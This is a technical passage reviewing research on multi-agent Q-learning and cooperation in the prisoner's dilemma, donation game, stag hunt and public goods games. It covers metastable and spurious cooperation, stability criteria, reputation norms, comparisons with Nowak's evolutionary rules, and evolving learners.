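The factor xᵢ, the probability of taking action i, is the only correction, but it has two consequences. First, the discount factor γ now matters. In a game with one state, the future term γ × best Q is the same for both actions, so a learner that updates both Q-values together adds the same amount to each and leaves the difference between them, which sets the policy, unchanged. Updating one Q-value at a time changes that difference. Second, the starting level of the Q-values matters, because the model must track all four Q-values (two for each learner) instead of two probabilities.

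The resting point is the same as before, since multiplying a rate by a positive number doesn't change where it is zero. The multiplication does change how learners approach that point and whether they reach it.

### Two million rounds of cooperation

Goll and colleagues ran Q-learning on the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, using α = 0.01, T = 1 and γ = 0.8. The learners had no memory of earlier rounds, so neither could reward or punish the other. In one run, they started with Q-values near zero and cooperated 90% and 70% of the time. Within a few hundred rounds both were cooperating almost always, and this lasted for about two million rounds. Then cooperation collapsed, and after another period of little change the two policies began to oscillate and never stopped. The timing varies between runs, but few modellers would have run the simulation long enough to see the collapse.

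This happens because the agents rarely update their Q-value for defection. At γ = 0.8, a reward of 3 in every round is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15, so Q-values that start near zero have to rise a lot. The agents cooperate more often than they defect, so cooperation's Q-value rises faster, which makes them cooperate even more. Suppose cooperation's Q-value has reached 15 when defection's has only reached 3. Against a cooperating partner, defecting is really worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17. But with a difference of 12 between its estimates, the agent defects about once in 163,000 rounds, and each defection raises the estimate by only 0.01 × (17 − 3) = 0.14. Defection's Q-value therefore needs more than a million rounds to catch up.

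This cooperation is metastable, meaning that it lasts a very long time without being a true resting point. The phase that follows is metastable for the same reason. One agent, A, defects nearly always. For its partner B, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting 5, so B cooperates 27% of the time. Given that, A should cooperate about a fifth of the time, but it tries cooperating so rarely that its estimate of cooperation's value stays too low. A second run, in which the learners started out cooperating 50% and 48% of the time, went straight into this phase and stayed there for about 70,000 rounds.

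Once A's estimate catches up, A cooperates more and B's rewards rise. B is mostly defecting, so it credits the improvement mainly to defection, and its own cooperation drops almost to zero. That lowers A's rewards from defecting, so A cooperates still more, and the two agents switch roles. The cycle then repeats with a shorter period. Each learner is always adapting to a partner that has since changed, which researchers call the moving-target problem.

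The oscillation depends on γ. At T = 1, the resting point attracts the learners when γ is below about 0.75. Above that, any difference between the two learners grows until they cycle. A larger γ increases the error caused by a lagging estimate. Suppose defecting starts to pay 1 more per round. The correct Q-values for defecting and cooperating rise by 2 and 1 at γ = 0.5, and by 5 and 4 at γ = 0.8, so the correct difference grows by 1 in both cases. But if defection's value adjusts first, the estimated difference temporarily grows by up to 2 at γ = 0.5 and up to 5 at γ = 0.8.

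With γ = 0, all of Goll and colleagues' runs eventually settled around the old resting point, so the standard equation for agents that ignore the future is still a good guide to where learners end up. Goll's thesis, *Analysis of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from a Statistical Physics Perspective* (2026), reports the same temporary cooperation and oscillation even in Q-learners that remember one round.

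### A false equilibrium

Unlike a softmax agent, which can almost stop trying an action, an ε-greedy learner keeps trying every action. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, still found spurious cooperation among ε-greedy learners, and in the averaged dynamics it never ends. They used the donation game, again without memory, in which mutual defection is the only true equilibrium at any exploration rate.

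Suppose b = 2, c = 1, γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, and two learners have identical Q-values that currently favour cooperation. Cooperation's value rises to about 2. Defecting against a cooperator is worth about 3, so occasional exploration slowly raises defection's value until it exceeds cooperation's. Both learners then switch to defection and earn almost nothing. Because they now update defection's value in nearly every round, it quickly drops below cooperation's again, and both return to cooperating. The two Q-values stay level with each other, and the learners spend nearly all their time cooperating.

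Geng and colleagues prove that this false equilibrium (they call it a pseudo-equilibrium) exists when

ε < 1 − √(c/b)

With b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.293. Their formula for the share of time in which cooperation has the higher Q-value gives these rates of cooperation, with exploratory moves included:

| Exploration rate ε | Cooperation at the false equilibrium | Cooperation under mutual defection |
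|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 10% |
| 0.29 | 55% | 14.5% |
| 0.3 | does not exist | 15% |

In any single round, defecting still earns 1 more than cooperating, but the learners' experience doesn't show this because they switch actions together. At ε = 0.2, a learner meets a cooperating partner 88% of the time when it cooperates and only 38% of the time when it defects, so both actions earn 0.76 on average. Modellers often reduce exploration to get a cleaner result, but this hides the advantage of defecting even more.

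Whether learners reach this state depends on their initial Q-values. When exploration is rare, even learners that initially prefer defection end up cooperating if cooperation's initial Q-value exceeds the value of mutual defection, which is only about 0.02 at ε = 0.01. They defect until defection's Q-value falls below cooperation's, and then the process described above begins. The derivation assumes that both learners start with the same Q-values and that random fluctuations average out. In practice, the learners' Q-values diverge, and the derivation does not show how stable the false equilibrium is when that happens.

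### Noise that helps

A learner that updates after a few rounds has noisy estimates because its sample is small. When cooperation and defection are both equilibria, this noise can move learners from one to the other.

Geng and colleagues demonstrate this in a stag hunt where two stag hunters get 4 each, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and a hare hunter gets 2 beside a stag hunter and 1 beside another hare hunter. All learners start out preferring hare, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1. A partner then hunts stag only 5% of the time, so hunting stag earns little on average over a large batch. But in a small batch, a learner may try stag only once, and its partner may happen to hunt stag that same time. A few such coincidences close together can lift stag's estimated value above hare's. In the simulations, learners switched to stag faster with smaller batches and kept hunting hare with large ones.

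The noise is proportional to 1/√B, where B is the batch size, so quadrupling the batch halves it. The waiting time is far more sensitive to batch size. In Geng and colleagues' approximation for rare exploration, the chance per update of leaving hare in this game shrinks roughly as exp(−0.625B), so adding 10 rounds to the batch multiplies the expected wait by about 500. The chance of going back from stag to hare shrinks as exp(−40B), so learners who have switched to stag tend to stay there. Similarly, the random fluctuations in a finite population are proportional to one over the square root of its size, and they can move the population from one stable state to another.

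Whether noise favours cooperation depends on the payoffs. Suppose a hare hunter got 3.5 beside a stag hunter and 2 beside another hare hunter. By the same formula, learners would then leave stag more easily than hare, and over a long run noise would work against cooperation. Geng and colleagues show that noise favours stag whenever stag earns more against a partner who chooses at random. A temporary rise in temperature also moved learners to stag under this condition.

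Barfuss and Meylahn (2022), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, found that sampling noise can also promote cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma between ε-greedy learners that remember both players' last actions. With this memory, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but cooperation can be one too, through the strategy win-stay, lose-shift. An agent that follows it cooperates if both players did the same thing last round and defects if they did different things. With an infinite batch, and therefore no sampling noise, at most 40–50% of random starting points led to this strategy. With batches of 4,096 or 2,048 rounds, depending on the payoffs, more than 80% of 1,000 runs reached it. The share that used it kept growing during the runs, while the shares that used the other two stable strategies rose at first and then fell. Barfuss and Meylahn hypothesise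 that noise dislodges learners from those two strategies more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift, but they have no theory of the fluctuations.

Their results suggest that some noise is better than none, but not that smaller batches are consistently better. Batch sizes from 1,000 to 10,000 showed no consistent pattern, and with α and ε between 0.1 and 0.2, batches of 3,000 to 5,000 gave the best results. Updating after every round also led to cooperation, but it took about a million rounds, compared with about a hundred thousand for the batch learners.

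### Checking a simulation

A modeller whose learners cooperate can start by running the simulation for longer. This test is easy, but continued cooperation is weak evidence, because the length of a metastable phase grows exponentially with the gap between the Q-values. If defection's value in the earlier example had stopped at 1 instead of 3, the phase would have lasted roughly six times as long. Goll and colleagues therefore advise watching every Q-value as well as the policy. During their two million rounds of cooperation, the policies barely changed, but the value of defecting rose slowly, which was a sign that cooperation would break down.

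Short runs can also hide real cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that a well-known 1996 study by Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites found little cooperation between Q-learners partly because its runs were too short. If exploration never stops, learners may keep moving between strategies. In that case, Meylahn and Schafer (2026) argue in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, researchers should measure the share of time the learners spend cooperating.

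Changing the starting values is a stronger test, provided the modeller tries both high and low ones. In Goll and colleagues' game, Q-values near zero produced the temporary cooperation and values around 25 removed it. No action in that game can be worth more than 25 (5 per round for ever), so whichever action the agent takes turns out worse than estimated. Its Q-value falls and the agent tries the other action, which keeps both estimates up to date. In Geng and colleagues' donation game, by contrast, high starting values lead to spurious cooperation and very low ones prevent it. Sensitivity to the starting values does not prove that cooperation is spurious, though, since a stag hunt has two real equilibria and the starting values can decide which one the agents reach.

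More exploration refreshes neglected estimates. With b = 2 and c = 1, raising ε from 0.2 to 0.3 eliminates the false equilibrium, and cooperation falls from 76% to 15%. But real cooperation can also break down when partners make too many random moves. Barfuss and Meylahn found little cooperation at ε = 0.3 and slow learning at ε = 0.03. The false equilibrium is also harder to remove when b is large relative to c. With b = 5 and c = 1, it exists up to ε = 0.55. Larger batches are a cleaner way to refresh the estimates because they don't change how the agents choose actions. If the learners in the earlier example, with values of 15 and 3, switched to very large batches, defection would overtake cooperation after about 200 updates. The false equilibrium disappears too, since both Q-values now move together and defection's ends up higher by c. In a stag hunt, agents who had learned to cooperate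 would continue to do so.

The modeller can also replace one learner with a program that always defects, and measure how much the program earns before the others adapt. In Goll and colleagues' game, a learner with values of 15 and 3 would keep cooperating with such a program for about 800 rounds, giving the program 5 each time instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. A constant defector earns much less against win-stay, lose-shift, which responds by alternating between cooperating and defecting. With Barfuss and Meylahn's payoffs of 1.5 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for mutual defection, the defector averages 0.75 a round, less than the 1 it would have earned by cooperating.

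The most direct test is to calculate whether an agent would gain by deviating. The modeller holds the other agents' policies fixed and works out each action's long-run reward in each state from the true payoffs, not the learners' estimates. Geng and colleagues prove that if the preferred action is strictly better than every alternative, for every agent and in every state, the policies are a stable resting point of the averaged learning dynamics. If some alternative is strictly better, no resting point exists at which the agents strictly prefer those actions. Their proof covers ε-greedy Q-learning, and a matching result covers actor-critic learning, a policy gradient method that also uses value estimates to guide the agent's updates.

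By this test, the two million rounds of cooperation were spurious, since defecting was worth 17 and cooperating 15. The false equilibrium also fails, because defecting always earns c more. Cooperation in the stag hunt passes, because a hunter who deserts gets 2 instead of 4. Against win-stay, lose-shift, a single defection earns 1.5, then 0 in the next round as both players defect, before cooperation resumes. Cooperating earns 1 in each of those two rounds, which is better if the agent values the next round more than half as much as the current one.

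In games with many states or neural-network policies, a modeller cannot compare every alternative strategy, but can train a new learner against frozen copies of the other agents and see whether it learns to exploit them. Failing to find a profitable deviation this way is weaker evidence than proving that none exists. A strategy that passes the test may also be hard for learners to reach. Barfuss and Meylahn calculated what would happen if learners with perfect information switched straight to their best response after every update. At most 1.6% of starting strategy pairs would lead to win-stay, lose-shift, whatever the payoffs, exploration rate and discount factor.

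## Under what conditions does cooperation pay for a learner?

The previous section's test for profitable deviations checks one game at a time. Geng and colleagues run the test with symbols instead of numbers, which gives general conditions on the benefit b, the cost c and the discount factor γ. They use the same stability criterion, which requires the prescribed action in every state to bring a strictly higher discounted return than any alternative. The discounted return is the sum of present and future rewards, with a reward t rounds away multiplied by γᵗ.

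### From a policy to a condition

If everyone follows a candidate policy from the next round onwards, the values of the actions satisfy the Bellman equations, one for each action in each state:

Q(state, action) = reward now + γ × Q(next state, prescribed action)

If chance affects the reward or the next state, the right-hand side is an average. Because the policy fixes all future actions, the equations are linear and have exactly one solution. If the policy meets the criterion, a small disturbance to the Q-values doesn't change any agent's preferred actions. The agents' experience therefore stays the same, and learning from it returns the Q-values to the solution.

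Take two learners who play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, remember the last round, and follow win-stay, lose-shift. Mutual cooperation earns each of them b − c = 2 a round, which is worth 2/(1 − γ) in total. A player who defects once earns 3, then 0 as both defect, and then 2 a round again, which is worth 3 + γ² × 2/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 20 and defecting 19.2. At γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 3.33 and defecting 3.53. In general, cooperating is better by

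γ(b − c) − c

A player who defects after mutual cooperation saves c now but loses one round of mutual cooperation in the next round. Win-stay, lose-shift is therefore stable when γ exceeds c/(b − c), a threshold of 0.5 here. The same condition applies after mutual defection, when the policy also prescribes cooperation. After a round in which only one player cooperated, the policy prescribes defection, and defecting is better at any γ.

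Grim trigger punishes more harshly. It prescribes cooperation only after mutual cooperation, so a single defection ends cooperation for good. The defector earns b once and nothing afterwards, which is less than the (b − c)/(1 − γ) from continued cooperation when γ > c/b, or 0.33 in this game. After a defection, cooperating would only reduce a player's payoff by c, so the punishment is stable too.

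### Tit-for-tat and the effect of exploration

Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action, is the best-known reciprocal strategy, but these learners cannot settle on it. Against a tit-for-tat partner, cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by c now and raises it by b in the next round, whatever happened in the last one. The learner therefore does best to cooperate after either action by its partner if γb is greater than c, and to defect after either action if γb is less than c. In both cases, tit-for-tat prescribes the wrong response to one of the partner's two actions. A patient learner drifts towards unconditional cooperation, which its partner can then exploit.

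In classical game theory, tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium when γ is above c/b. Retaliating would lower the players' payoffs, but two players who start by cooperating and never make mistakes never have to do it. Learners occasionally defect when they explore, so their partners retaliate and learn that doing so lowers their own payoff.

Exploration also makes grim trigger fragile. Suppose ε = 0.1, so that each player takes the non-preferred action 5% of the time. Once someone has defected, the pair returns to mutual cooperation only if both cooperate by accident in the same round, a 1 in 400 chance. Two such players would cooperate in only 7% of their moves. Very patient learners also stop punishing, because they value a return to mutual cooperation so highly that they do better by cooperating every round until the partner cooperates by accident. With b = 3 and c = 1, this happens when γ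 is above 0.97.

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from an accidental defection after one round of mutual defection. The discount factor γ needed for cooperation to pay still rises with the exploration rate ε, because a player who cooperates is less certain of cooperation in return. If ε is above about 0.23 in this game, no discount factor is high enough.

| Policy | Stable when exploration is rare | With b = 3, c = 1 | With ε = 0.1 as well | Cooperation at ε = 0.1 |
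|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Always | Any γ | Any γ | 5% |
| Grim trigger | γ > c/b | γ > 0.33 | 0.39 < γ < 0.97 | 7% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | γ > c/(b − c) | γ > 0.5 | γ > 0.65 | 86% |
| Tit-for-tat | Never | Never | Never | – |
| Always cooperate | Never | Never | Never | – |

In Geng and colleagues' simulations with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, learners who began by always defecting switched to win-stay, lose-shift, helped by batch noise.

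The learning rate also matters in practice, although the conditions omit it because their derivation assumes slow learning. Zheng and colleagues describe two Q-learners in a game equivalent to the donation game with b = 1.2 and c = 0.2, where the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift is only γ = 0.2. The learners cooperated at high levels only if they valued the future and had a low learning rate, which let them retain past experience.

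*Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners’ dilemma* (2021) proves that equilibria between learners who remember two rounds remain equilibria when both can remember more, so the extra memory gives neither learner a better strategy to switch to.

### Reputation

Reciprocity is harder when partners rarely meet again, but a player can still respond to how a partner treated others. In Geng and colleagues' reputation model, agents with good or bad reputations are randomly paired to play the donation game. A player knows its partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise treats the partner as good. Under the simplest social norm, image scoring, cooperating earns a good reputation and defecting a bad one. A discriminator cooperates with good partners and defects against bad ones.

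Among discriminators, a player who defects against a good partner saves c. In the next round, the new partner recognises the bad reputation with probability q and refuses to cooperate, which costs the player b. Cooperating is therefore better if

γq > c/b

With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, a learner benefits from cooperating only if the probability q that players know their partner's reputation is at least 37%. If q is below one third, the learner will defect however close γ is to 1.

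This derivation requires agents to defect against bad partners and lets them learn only how to treat good ones. Without that restriction, discriminators would fail for the same reason as tit-for-tat. Under image scoring, refusing to help a bad partner damages the refuser's own reputation, so whenever an agent gains by cooperating with good partners, it also gains by cooperating with bad ones.

Better norms distinguish justified from unjustified defection. Under stern judging, a player earns a good reputation by helping a good partner or refusing a bad one, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) showed that this norm can emerge under natural selection. Stern judging is one of the "leading eight" norms, which evolutionary theorists had found can sustain cooperation when each is paired with a matching policy. Geng and colleagues find that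 all eight are stable under learning when γ > c/b, as long as players always know reputations and rarely explore.

### Shared surroundings and larger groups

Cooperation can pay even if no player responds to anyone's past behaviour, as long as the surroundings respond. In Geng and colleagues' two-state donation game, cooperating gives the partner b_A in a productive state and a smaller benefit b_B in a degraded one. The next round takes place in the productive state if both players cooperate and in the degraded state otherwise. If the partner always cooperates, a player who defects saves c and receives b_B instead of b_A in the next round. Cooperating in both states is therefore stable when

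γ > c/(b_A − b_B)

With b_A = 3, b_B = 1.5 and c = 1, the threshold for γ is 0.67. Unconditional cooperation is never stable in the ordinary repeated game, but it can be stable here because defection leads to the degraded state, where cooperation brings a smaller benefit. Agents could also cooperate only in the productive state, which requires just γ > c/b_A. But this policy resembles grim trigger and is similarly fragile, since the pair can leave the degraded state only if both cooperate by accident.

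The group version is a public goods game with k members, in which the multiplier is r_A in a prosperous state and r_B in a degraded one. The chance of degradation equals the share of members who defect, and recovery requires everyone to contribute. A member of a fully cooperative group who withholds a contribution of 1 saves 1 but loses r_A/k from its own share of the pot. It also creates a 1/k chance of degradation, which would cost it r_A − r_B in the next round. Contributing in the prosperous state is therefore better if

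k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

In the degraded state, a single defector prevents recovery. If γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1, recovery is worth at least as much as the contribution, and members contribute whatever the size of the group. If it is less than 1, they contribute only when the group size k is below a second limit, r_B/(1 − γ(r_A − r_B)).

With r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999, γ(r_A − r_B) is about 1.6 and the first limit is 4.4, so groups of three and four can sustain full cooperation but groups of five cannot. At γ = 0.3, groups of three are within the first limit of 3.28 but exceed the second limit of 2.3, so members would stop contributing in the degraded state. Greater patience helps less here than in a pair. Even as γ approaches 1, groups larger than 2r_A − r_B, or 4.4 members, can't sustain full cooperation, because each member has only a small effect on what happens next.

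### The same thresholds under natural selection

Many of these formulas resemble results from evolutionary biology. Ito and Tanimoto (2018), in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, credit Martin Nowak with reducing the many proposed explanations of cooperation to five mechanisms. Nowak's 2006 paper, *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives a condition for each.

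| Mechanism | Condition under natural selection | Condition under learning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | Chance of meeting again > c/b | γ > c/b for grim trigger; γ > c/(b − c) for win-stay, lose-shift |
| Indirect reciprocity | Chance of knowing a reputation > c/b | γq > c/b |
| Network reciprocity | b/c > average number of neighbours | The two limits on group size above |
| Kin selection | Genetic relatedness > c/b | – |
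| Group selection | b/c > 1 + group size/number of groups | – |

For direct reciprocity, Nowak compares tit-for-tat with constant defection. If a pair meets again with probability w after each round, two tit-for-tat players earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each on average, and a constant defector earns b from a tit-for-tat player. Tit-for-tat resists defectors when w > c/b. The calculation is the same as for grim trigger, with w in place of γ, because the chance that a reward never arrives lowers its expected value just as discounting lowers its present value. Since w describes the relationship and γ the agent, both apply to a learner whose partner may leave, and the effective discount factor is γw.

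The condition for reputation, γq > c/b, also becomes Nowak's condition as γ approaches 1. Ito and Tanimoto (2020) point out in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’* that direct and indirect reciprocity have the same payoff matrix under Nowak's rules.

Tit-for-tat fares differently under selection and learning because selection acts on the total payoffs of whole strategies, while a Q-learner compares single actions in each state. Tit-for-tat does well under selection if its only rival is constant defection, but a Q-learner can drop the retaliation and keep the rest of the strategy. Geng and colleagues also tested learners that chose between 100 complete strategies according to their long-run payoffs, with b = 5 and c = 1. These learners behaved much more like an evolving population, moving from constant defection to tit-for-tat and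 then to a generous version that cooperates after about a quarter of defections. They then cycled between generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and a strategy that does the opposite of the partner's last move, while cooperation stayed close to 100%.

The difference also affects social norms. When bad partners are rare, a strategy that cooperates with everyone does almost as well as one that refuses bad partners, so selection against it is weak. Unconditional cooperation can then spread and make the population vulnerable to defectors. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* reports such cycles and finds that almost all of the leading eight have difficulty evolving when there is noise. Geng and colleagues' criterion counts every state equally, however rarely it occurs, so it can classify a norm as stable even if the agents get little practice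 at refusing bad partners. Their result also assumes perfect knowledge of reputations, so it is weak evidence about noisy populations.

Networks help cooperation in Nowak's model because cooperators form clusters and mostly benefit each other. Clustering gives a learner with fixed neighbours no incentive to cooperate, because defecting still saves it the cost of cooperating. In Geng and colleagues' model, the incentive comes from the changing environment, and having fewer connections helps cooperation mainly by making the learners' estimates noisier.

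### Do learners find cooperation?

Defection is also stable in most of these games, so learners may never reach the cooperative equilibrium. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has many equilibria, and McAvoy (2025) notes that the long-term outcome depends on how the agents learn.

In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Anastassacos, García and colleagues trained ten Q-learners in a donation game with c = 1 and γ = 0.99. A central observer assigned reputations by stern judging. At b = 5, γ was far above the threshold of 0.2 for rare exploration, and an evolutionary model with the same norm predicted about 70% cooperation. But the learners cooperated hardly more than under a norm that gave everyone a bad reputation. Even at b = 10, cooperation reached only about 40%.

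Reputation turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, in which a learner benefits from discriminating between good and bad reputations only if enough others do too. Early in training the others behave erratically, so a good reputation brings little reward. The learners also have to agree on what the reputation labels mean, since a population could just as well cooperate with agents labelled "bad".

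Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies at b = 5. The first was to replace some learners with fixed discriminators. When these made up 20% of the population, the remaining learners reliably adopted the same policy. The second was an "introspective" reward, which mixed an agent's actual payoff with what it would have earned against a copy of itself. This raised cooperation to as much as 75%, but some learners still interpreted the labels in the opposite way from others. Combining this reward with only 5% fixed discriminators gave at least 90% cooperation.

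The introspective reward is weaker evidence that reputation works, because it changes the dilemma. If an agent gives weight v to the imagined encounter and its partner has the same reputation, cooperating raises its reward by vb − c. At b = 5 and c = 1, any weight above 20% makes cooperation the better action, even for an agent that ignores future rewards. The fixed discriminators are better evidence because they don't change the learners' rewards.

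The task was harder when the learners also had to assign the reputations. Without help they defected. Making half the population fixed discriminators produced only 30% cooperation among the rest. Adding introspective rewards raised this to 80%, usually with image scoring as the norm.

In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) trained 500 Q-learners that observed their own reputation as well as their partner's. They learned to cooperate under stern judging and under simple standing, where a player becomes bad only by refusing to help a good partner. Cooperation collapsed under image scoring and the other norms tested. In the successful runs, discriminators and defectors competed until the discriminators reached a critical mass, after which cooperation spread quickly. Stern judging required fewer discriminators than simple standing.

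Chiva Gil attributes the difference from the 2021 results to the learning algorithm and to what the agents observe. Noisy updates helped, as did updates that corrected for how often an agent tried each action. Reputation may therefore still be useful to learners despite the 2021 failure, which shows that a good norm alone is not enough.

Other researchers have given learners more control over whom they reward. Ren, Yao, Li and colleagues trained agents to assign reputations from local observations, without a preset norm, and found that this increased cooperation on spatial networks, partly because cooperators clustered. Turrini and co-authors let players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma leave their partner for a random stranger, and cooperation emerged even though players knew nothing about a new partner's past. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), agents with a high reputation give more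 weight to information from neighbours when learning, which also promotes cooperation.

Agents that reciprocate can also influence selfish learners in more complicated games. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) designed a learning algorithm that reciprocates its partners' behaviour, and found that it led groups containing selfish learners to more cooperative outcomes. The fixed discriminators had a similar effect, but they did not learn, whereas these reciprocating agents did.

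### A reciprocal strategy found by learning

Learning can also be used to search for strategies that then compete in an evolving population. Only 16 deterministic strategies respond to just the last round, but Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin (2026) count 65,536 that respond to the last two in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched this larger space with Q-learning in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*. Their agents played 20-round prisoner's dilemmas, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, against each other and against "mentors" that used known strategies. The agents aimed both to earn a high payoff and to outscore their opponents.

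The search produced a strategy that Su and colleagues call memory-two bilateral reciprocity. Its first move is random, and its main rules afterwards are:

- In the second round, cooperate if you cooperated and your opponent defected.
- After two consecutive rounds of mutual defection, cooperate.
- Otherwise, copy your opponent's last move.

When two players use this strategy and only one cooperates in the first round, both cooperate from the second round onwards, whereas two tit-for-tat players would alternate between cooperating and defecting forever. If two players with this strategy both start by defecting, they cooperate from the third round. A constant defector gains little from the second rule, because its opponent cooperates only every third round. It averages 2.33 per round, less than the 3 it could earn from mutual cooperation.

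Su and colleagues then put the strategy into a population with 15 others, including generous tit-for-tat and several designed to control the opponent's payoff. Agents copied more successful players by the Fermi rule. Without the new strategy, generous tit-for-tat became the most common and the average payoff reached 2.900. When the new strategy was included, it took over and the average rose to 2.938, which is what it earns against itself over 20 rounds, where its only losses come from the random first moves. Its advantage over other cooperative strategies is therefore mostly a faster start, which matters less in longer games. In games of 1,000 rounds, it still took over in about 90% of runs.

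The strategy also did well on networks and against more than 10,000 randomly chosen memory-one strategies. It still made up about 77% of the population when 10% of updates introduced a random strategy. It did worse in games where taking turns to exploit each other gives higher payoffs than mutual cooperation, because it had learned in a game where steady cooperation was best. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) supports Su and colleagues' choice to test strategies in evolving populations rather than only in pairs. But a strategy's success depends on its opponents. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* describes tournaments with 195 strategies, in which supposedly dominant ones often did poorly against more varied opponents.

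Su and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of payoffs, no opponent can earn more against the strategy than it would from mutual cooperation. They also prove that selection does not favour any mutant replacing the strategy in a large population. By the rules above, however, the strategy fails Geng and colleagues' criterion. Suppose two players have been cooperating for several rounds and one defects by accident. Both then copy each other's last move, so each alternates between 5 and 0 and averages 2.5 a round. The player who suffered the defection could restore mutual cooperation, worth 3 a round, by forgiving it once, which is better than retaliating if γ is above 2/3. A patient Q-learner would therefore abandon the retaliation, as it would with tit-for-tat.

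The weakness does not matter when players make no mistakes, because they never reach that state. In Su and colleagues' simulations, the strategy remained dominant when players made mistakes in 1% of moves. At 5%, it shared the population with generous tit-for-tat, which forgives 30% of defections.

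## What happens when evolution acts on the learners themselves?

In Su and colleagues' evolutionary simulations, learning ended before evolution began, so agents inherited a strategy and never revised it. But a population can also evolve while its members are still learning. Agents then inherit traits that shape how they learn, such as how much they explore or which outcomes they find rewarding, so selection affects their behaviour only through what they learn.

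### Learners that die and reproduce

Mintz and Fu (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, combine the two processes in a public goods game. If k agents contribute, everyone receives a reward f(k), and each contributor pays 1. Because f can be any function, the third contribution may be worth more or less than the first. The agents remember nothing except their two Q-values, so they cannot reciprocate. One time step works like this:

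1. Each agent contributes or defects, using the softmax rule at temperature T.
2. Each agent receives f(k), and contributors pay 1.
3. Each agent updates the Q-value of the action it took.
4. Each agent dies with a small probability, the turnover rate, independently of the others.
5. For every death, the model draws a parent from the other agents, with a probability proportional to exp(average payoff so far). The parent's offspring, which may carry a mutation, fills the vacancy.

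An agent that has averaged 1 more than another is therefore 2.7 times as likely to become a parent.

The turnover rate sets the balance between learning and evolution because it determines how long agents have to learn. An agent lives for 1/(turnover rate) steps on average, or 100 steps at a rate of 0.01. In the ordinary Moran process, where one agent dies at every step, a member of a population of five would live for only five steps on average. With α = 0.1, a Q-value keeps 59% of its starting value after five updates and almost none of it after 100. When turnover is high, agents die before they have learned much, so their behaviour depends mostly on what they started with.

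In the simulations, a higher turnover rate raised contributions at some temperatures and made no difference at others. *An evolutionary approach to Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mintz and Fu, 2023) presented an earlier version of the model, which replaced at most one agent per step and was more likely to remove low earners. In that version, turnover also helped in public goods games but had little effect in the prisoner's dilemma.

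Selection is unlikely to explain the increases in the 2024 model. The whole population plays as one group, so free-riders get higher payoffs than contributors, as in Foster and colleagues' game, and selection among agents of the same age favours them. More likely, newcomers start out undecided and contribute half the time, which raises the average if experienced agents contribute less often. Mintz and Fu don't make clear whether newcomers start afresh. One of their captions describes selection as acting on strategies, which implies that offspring inherit them, but in their conclusion they propose inherited strategies as a future extension.

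The temperature had a clearer effect. In the simulations shown, contributions were highest at intermediate temperatures and fell back towards 50% as T rose further. At low temperatures, agents can get stuck with whichever action happened to earn rewards early on.

### Selection on exploration

In Mintz and Fu's second model, the temperature evolves. The model uses adaptive dynamics, a method from evolutionary biology that assumes mutations are so rare that each one either takes over or dies out before the next appears. So the population consists of residents, who all have the same temperature, and occasionally one mutant with a different one.

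The calculation puts the mutant in a group with residents and starts everyone at a 50% chance of contributing. Each agent's probability of contributing, x, then follows the softmax learning equation for two actions:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[payoff difference − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

The payoff difference is what an agent gains on average by contributing instead of defecting. If k others contribute, the gain is f(k + 1) − f(k) − 1, and the model averages this over the possible values of k. Mutant and residents have separate equations, linked because each agent's payoff difference depends on what the others do. Once learning has settled, the model compares payoffs:

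invasion fitness = mutant's payoff among residents − resident's payoff among residents

If this is positive, the mutant spreads and its temperature becomes the new resident temperature. If it is negative, the mutant probably dies out. Repeating the calculation with small mutations traces the likely path of evolution. The method completely separates the timescales of learning and evolution, since selection depends only on the payoff agents earn after learning has settled.

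Mintz and Fu found that selection could raise the temperature, lower it or settle it at an intermediate value, depending on the reward function. To see what separates these cases, they mapped the three-player games in which f(0) = 0, f(3) = m and an extra contribution never reduces the reward. For a given m, the amounts that the first and second contributions add to the reward determine the game. For each game on the map, they started at T = 0.05 and raised the temperature in small steps for as long as mutants with slightly higher temperatures could invade, up to a maximum of 1.

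For m above 3, the map divides clearly into two regions. Selection favours more exploration when f(2), the reward from two contributions, exceeds a threshold that depends on m. Mintz and Fu conjecture this threshold but do not derive it. For smaller m, selection mostly favours less exploration. They point out that every contribution can add more than its cost of 1 only when m is above 3.

The equations suggest a reason for it. Greater exploration directly reduces an agent's payoff, because the agent chooses the less profitable action more often. But its groupmates are also learning and adapt to what it does. If f(2) is already close to m, the third contribution adds little, so an agent has a stronger reason to contribute when another member fails to.

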